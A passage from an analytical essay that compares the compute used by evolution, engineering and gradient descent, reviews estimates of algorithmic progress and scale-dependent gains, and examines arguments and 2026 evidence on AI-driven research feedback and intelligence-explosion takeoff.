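*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives the record of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. It also includes a figure for computation. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

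Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 10¹⁵ times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms close part of that gap, because the anchor estimates the requirement with 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. If they became six times as efficient each year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰. A gap of 10 to 12 orders of magnitude remains.

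The anchor has held up as an upper bound. Models now do a large share of what human experts do, with a tiny fraction of the computation it allowed. Developers got this far without rerunning evolution, so it no longer matters much for the bound how much computation simulating an environment would take, or whether evolution on Earth was unusually lucky. But the bound is so loose that it is of little use for predicting dates. Growth of fifteen orders of magnitude takes about 15 years at 10.7 times a year, and 27 years at the rate Cotra assumed.

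The anchor overestimated the computation engineers would need by at least ten orders of magnitude, unless today's models lack something that only vastly more computation can supply. Cotra never offered the anchor as a best guess, so she gave it only 10% of the weight.

Evolved people wrote the models' training text, so the gap doesn't mean that gradient descent is 10¹⁵ times more efficient than natural selection. If we included those people's evolution in a model's computation, the total would be 10⁴¹ + 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still about 10⁴¹.

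### Compute-equivalent gain

We could estimate the computation used in engineering the same way as for evolution, by counting the operations in engineers' brains. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 1,000 researchers working 2,000 hours a year for ten years perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the limit Kaplan gives for most Claude models. But we have no reason to think that an operation in a brain does as much useful work as one on a chip, and the total leaves out the researchers' education and their experiments.

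The more common method measures what the engineers achieved. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) defines an improvement's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test, and each tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points. Engineers then teach the model to use a web browser, and it scores 57. Without the browser, reaching 57 would have taken 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much training computation, so the browser's compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

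Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers can add after training, such as tools, better prompts, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Adding one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

An improvement's gain depends on the test. The browser might add nothing on an arithmetic test, so its gain there would be 1. Multiplying the gains of separate improvements also doesn't reliably give their combined gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a set of improvements to small language models one at a time, and the product of the gains was 21.7. The gain from using all of them together was only 7.9.

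### How fast algorithms improve

Adding up such gains over the years gives a rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years. Cotra expected slower progress on harder goals and assumed a gain of about 1.3 times a year, but progress was faster. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to researchers having already found most of the easy savings on that image task.

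*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total gain from better algorithms of about 22,000-fold. For newer models, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, then uses data on training computation to estimate how much of the rise in capability came from more computation and how much from better software. With this method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates software progress at about sixfold a year.

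| Estimate | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3× |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI's figure, as used by Astral Codex Ten | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | about 6× |

The Claude figure fits the higher rates of algorithmic progress. Training computation grew at most a thousandfold in six years, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10²⁶. In that time, algorithmic progress of threefold a year compounds to a factor of about 730, and sixfold a year to about 47,000. Kaplan attributes the models' low training computation to rapid algorithmic progress.

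### One improvement, several equivalents

All the rates in the table are based on the assumption that an improvement is a fixed multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

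This happens when one method's error falls faster than another's as computation C grows. Suppose the old method's error is proportional to C^(−a) and the new one's to C^(−b), with b larger than a. Setting the two errors equal gives:

compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, it grows with C, so the same invention gives a larger gain to a company with a larger budget. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as changes to activation functions, seem to give the same gain at every scale, and each gain is less than a factor of two.

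Algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the largest compute budgets. The move from LSTMs to transformers multiplied the gain by 352, a better balance between model size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress may have given about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) would give in ten years.

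The rate of progress then depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network on each token. The models get bigger each year but are otherwise unchanged. Their gain over ordinary transformers is a constant 2, so algorithmic progress is zero by that comparison, but their gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. All of that growth comes from larger budgets. The gain over LSTMs grows with the 0.35 power of training computation, which has been rising about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.35 is 1.63.

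*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this effect and judged it negligible, because letting a and b change over time barely improved the fit to past models. But new algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data. Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared old and new methods at equal budgets. However, their largest network had only 29 million parameters, and the figures of 77 and 352 are extrapolations.

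*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. The usual formula is A × T, and the alternative, an extreme case, is min(A, T) × T. If A is 100 and T is 10, the second formula gives 100. Doubling A leaves the result at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. Under the first formula, doubling either one doubles the result. The paper adds that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, in which case the past pattern need not continue.

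How often someone measures progress also matters. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that compares its newest method with one from a few months ago, at its current scale, will count little of this growth as new progress, while a historian who compares the newest method with an LSTM will count a lot of it.

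The choice of performance measure can also change the compute equivalent. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvements between them have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 when measured by loss, but a clearly higher gain when measured by the index.

### FLOP as a common scale

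FLOP refers to a different quantity for each of the three optimizers, so the shared unit makes them look more alike than they are. For gradient descent, it is the number of operations a computer performed. For natural selection, it is the number a hypothetical simulation would need. For engineering, it is usually the ratio of compute between two training runs.

Some changes of method leave the ranking the same. Even at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's published range, which comes to 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP in total, evolution used about a trillion times as much computation as most Claude models. But the ranking changes if we add the computation done by the people who wrote the training text to the models' totals. Rankings of improvements to AI can also reverse between small experiments and full scale because, as Davidson notes, some algorithms make performance worse at small scales and better at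 large ones.

Developers know their training computation to within a few percent but rarely publish it. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude. Outsiders' errors are small compared with the uncertainty about evolution, where the choice of neuron model alone changes the estimate by up to ten orders of magnitude.

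Computation is most useful as a scale for predicting results, provided the method stays the same. Kaplan says pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and developers can extend the curve of loss against computation to a larger run before paying for it. A compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between two such curves, one for each version of the method. We can't draw a curve for natural selection because we have only one result, human intelligence. Nobody knows to within a factor of a billion how much computation that result took, and we can't see what a tenth as much would have produced.

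## What a ranking adds to arguments about takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one. He called this an intelligence explosion. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky used a history of optimizers to support a similar conclusion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those essays and the economist Robin Hanson's replies.

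### The argument from optimizers

The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection is a slow optimizer that took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to human brains.
2. Human brains are much faster. People can produce complex new designs in hours, while selection takes millions of years.
3. Neither has done much to improve the process that does the optimizing. Sex changed how selection works, and science changed how people think, but such changes are rare, and inventors still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers.
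4. An AI that could redesign itself would improve that process directly, so its progress could be much faster than ours.

One objection is that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answers that selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant strength, and that each step towards human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last.

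*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates the question using an analogy with nuclear reactors. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, k would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor in Chicago had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

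Yudkowsky looks for evidence about AI's k in human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took no longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. If intelligence had become much harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time, so the later gains may have taken more selection than the dates suggest.

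Yudkowsky argues that engineers can plan ahead, so they should find any given improvement easier than natural selection did. If this ranking is right, the difficulty of each improvement for evolution would be an upper limit on its difficulty for engineers. But successive improvements could still get harder for engineers where they got easier for evolution. For instance, the early steps might be far easier for engineers than for selection, and the later ones only slightly easier. Yudkowsky considers this possible but unlikely.

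### Hanson's replies

Hanson treated the 2008 theory as a prediction about history. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, growth should have accelerated most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most when cells, sex, writing and science appeared. Hanson listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. At most two of them changed the optimizing process. More recently, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors. Hanson doubts that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

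Another of Hanson's examples is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had understood the main ideas years before almost anyone else, but it didn't become radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

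Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, and that he would instead measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. A new type of wolf that uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting may replace the old type even though the same territory can now support fewer wolves, so a count of wolves would show a decline. Yudkowsky also denied claiming that only changes to the optimizing process matter, and said that an ordinary innovation can make many others possible.

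Earlier in the exchange, Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause an acceleration if earlier ones didn't cause the accelerations of the past. This is a good objection to using history as evidence for step 4, but it doesn't show that self-improving AI would be slow. Hanson's own forecast isn't slow either. Based on past growth, he predicts that AI could lead to a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

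### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the speed of human progress came from a one-time change in how much learning could accumulate across generations. Natural selection adjusts the genes that set up an animal's learning, not what the animal knows, and does so only once per generation. The animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on knowledge through language and culture, what they learned began to build up, and human abilities grew much faster than the brain changed.

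Pope sees no comparable gap in AI, because gradient descent directly adjusts what a network has learned, and developers already pass data, code and weights on to later models. He therefore sees no similar body of wasted learning that AI could start to use. On this view, step 2 compares selection to brains plus thousands of years of culture, and the difference between them does not help predict the next step.

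Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but it leaves others. Pope accepts that AI could speed up its own development by doing AI research. We can study that possibility without knowing how brains compare with natural selection.

### What a number would change

Suppose researchers estimated that people get a million times as many outcome bits per evaluation as natural selection does, then corrected the figure to a thousand. A forecaster would have little reason to change any predicted date for takeoff, because neither figure measures how fast AI does research compared with people, or how much harder AI becomes to improve as it gets better.

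In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Suppose AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and more and more slowly if recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence. Here too, a ranking of optimizers could at best give the optimization power at the start, but the shape of the curve depends on how recalcitrance changes.

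We also can't observe optimization power and recalcitrance separately. If a system gains 10 points a year, its power could be 100 and its recalcitrance 10, or they could be 1,000 and 100.

### The same history on different scales

Whether progress looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a species gains exactly 1 outcome bit per generation. After 10 generations, the chance of a random genome doing as well is one in 1,024, and after 20 it is about one in a million. The same progress is linear when measured in bits but exponential when measured by improbability, which doubles every generation.

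If an optimizer corrects one switch a minute on the panel of 100 switches, its score rises at a constant rate, but its outcome bits increase faster and faster because later switches add more bits than earlier ones.

Nobody knows how much intelligence each extra cubic centimetre of brain adds, which weakens the evidence from human evolution. Even if brain size grew steadily, intelligence may not have. Depending on the scale used, the increase in intelligence at the step to *Homo sapiens* was as large as the one before it or ten times larger.

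A claim that growth will be explosive therefore means little until we tie the scale to something in the world, such as the time it takes to cure a disease or the number of researchers that a set of chips can replace. The claim that a quantity will approach infinity by a certain date is less sensitive to scale. Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line, but it doesn't move a vertical asymptote, the date at which a curve goes to infinity.

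### The research-feedback model

Current takeoff forecasts mostly use a model of how research effort improves AI software. The main quantity is software efficiency, which doubles when AI needs half as much computation for the same performance. This scale has a practical meaning, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run roughly twice as many AI researchers.

The returns parameter, r, measures how much efficiency improves as research grows. Davidson gives a common way of estimating it:

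r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles, r is 2. If research input has to double twice for efficiency to double once, r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice as many AI researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of:

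2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
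| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten | 512 years | 5 years | 20 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. When r is 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 20.5 months. That is impossible, so r has to fall as software approaches its limits.

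In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that past rates of improvement suggest the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also think AI researchers could find ways around two bottlenecks: training a new system takes months, and testing ideas can require a lot of computation.

Duplicated work is another bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that independently write the same paper are no more useful than one. Suppose that twice as many researchers make research only 1.41 times as fast. If r is still 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, instead of 71%. The threshold remains at r = 1, because estimates of r from past research already include the duplication.

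Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add three parameters to r: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from working in parallel. Forethought, the research organization that published the paper, reports a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

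Feedback could also run through the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors. Growth in the simulation heads to infinity within six years.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than economic models of this kind suggest. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. For example, a quantity equal to 2^(t²) after t years would be 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 at the end of the first four years. It doubles more times each year than in the year before, but it is finite on every date.

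Estimates of r can also be too high, because some new methods work better at larger scales and the amount of computation would hardly grow during a software-only takeoff. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, the gain in efficiency appears to be 3.3-fold. Davidson suggests testing the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

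The numbers are invented, and Davidson expects the real correction to be small. But a correction as large as these numbers imply would lower the growth rate of efficiency by 24%. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91 and turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

This model doesn't include a score for natural selection. Selection could be a thousand or a billion times less efficient than people without changing r, because r compares AI research with its own past results. Estimating the initial speed-up requires comparing optimizers, but only AI and human researchers doing the same work.

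### A guide to the limits

Comparisons with brains could still help estimate one parameter, how far software is from its limits. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times as much. If the model and the brain end up equally capable, software efficiency could increase by a factor of at least 100, or nearly seven doublings, before it reached a limit.

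The comparison is rough because a model knows far more subjects than one person, and a person starts with an evolved brain. The brain is also not the limit on efficiency. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author says they asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level. The author calls the estimates those people gave "especially speculative" and agrees that a wider range would be reasonable.

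In the example where r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, software would become 100 times more efficient after about 18 months and a million times more efficient after about 20. Raising the limit on efficiency gains from 100-fold to a million-fold makes the takeoff 10,000 times larger but only about two months longer. A better comparison with brains could improve forecasts of how far a takeoff would go, but it would help little in predicting whether one would start.

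### What the measurements of 2026 show

Cotra and Denain of METR found that the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up about sevenfold in early 2026. If feedback from AI research caused the speedup, it would be early evidence for the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the acceleration "remarkable", and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes it as further evidence that progress is speeding up.

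A rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have quickly added a backlog of computation. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From 2022 to late 2026, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.045 a year, less than a third of the recent rate of 0.156.

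If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, but if AI research is speeding itself up, the fast rate should continue or increase.

The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it used only a small sample of text. The scale is a problem here too, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a recent model. That drop removed 25% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, and 71% if it is 0.7.

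Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models.

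Increases in capability scores also have competing explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. But each company sped up only once and by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

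Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of the research directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the level of automation. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

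These figures don't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people still supervised the work that Claude led, or higher, because Claude also helped with most of the rest. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in ability. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating to leading, so a small improvement can make many tasks count at once.

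METR examined the question with extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

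To estimate r, outsiders would also need to know how fast research input is growing. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year (2.6 doublings), r is 2.6 when research input doubles each year, but only 0.86 when it grows eightfold (three doublings). The same rate of progress is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's computation. That would show how fast software efficiency is improving, but not how fast research input is growing.
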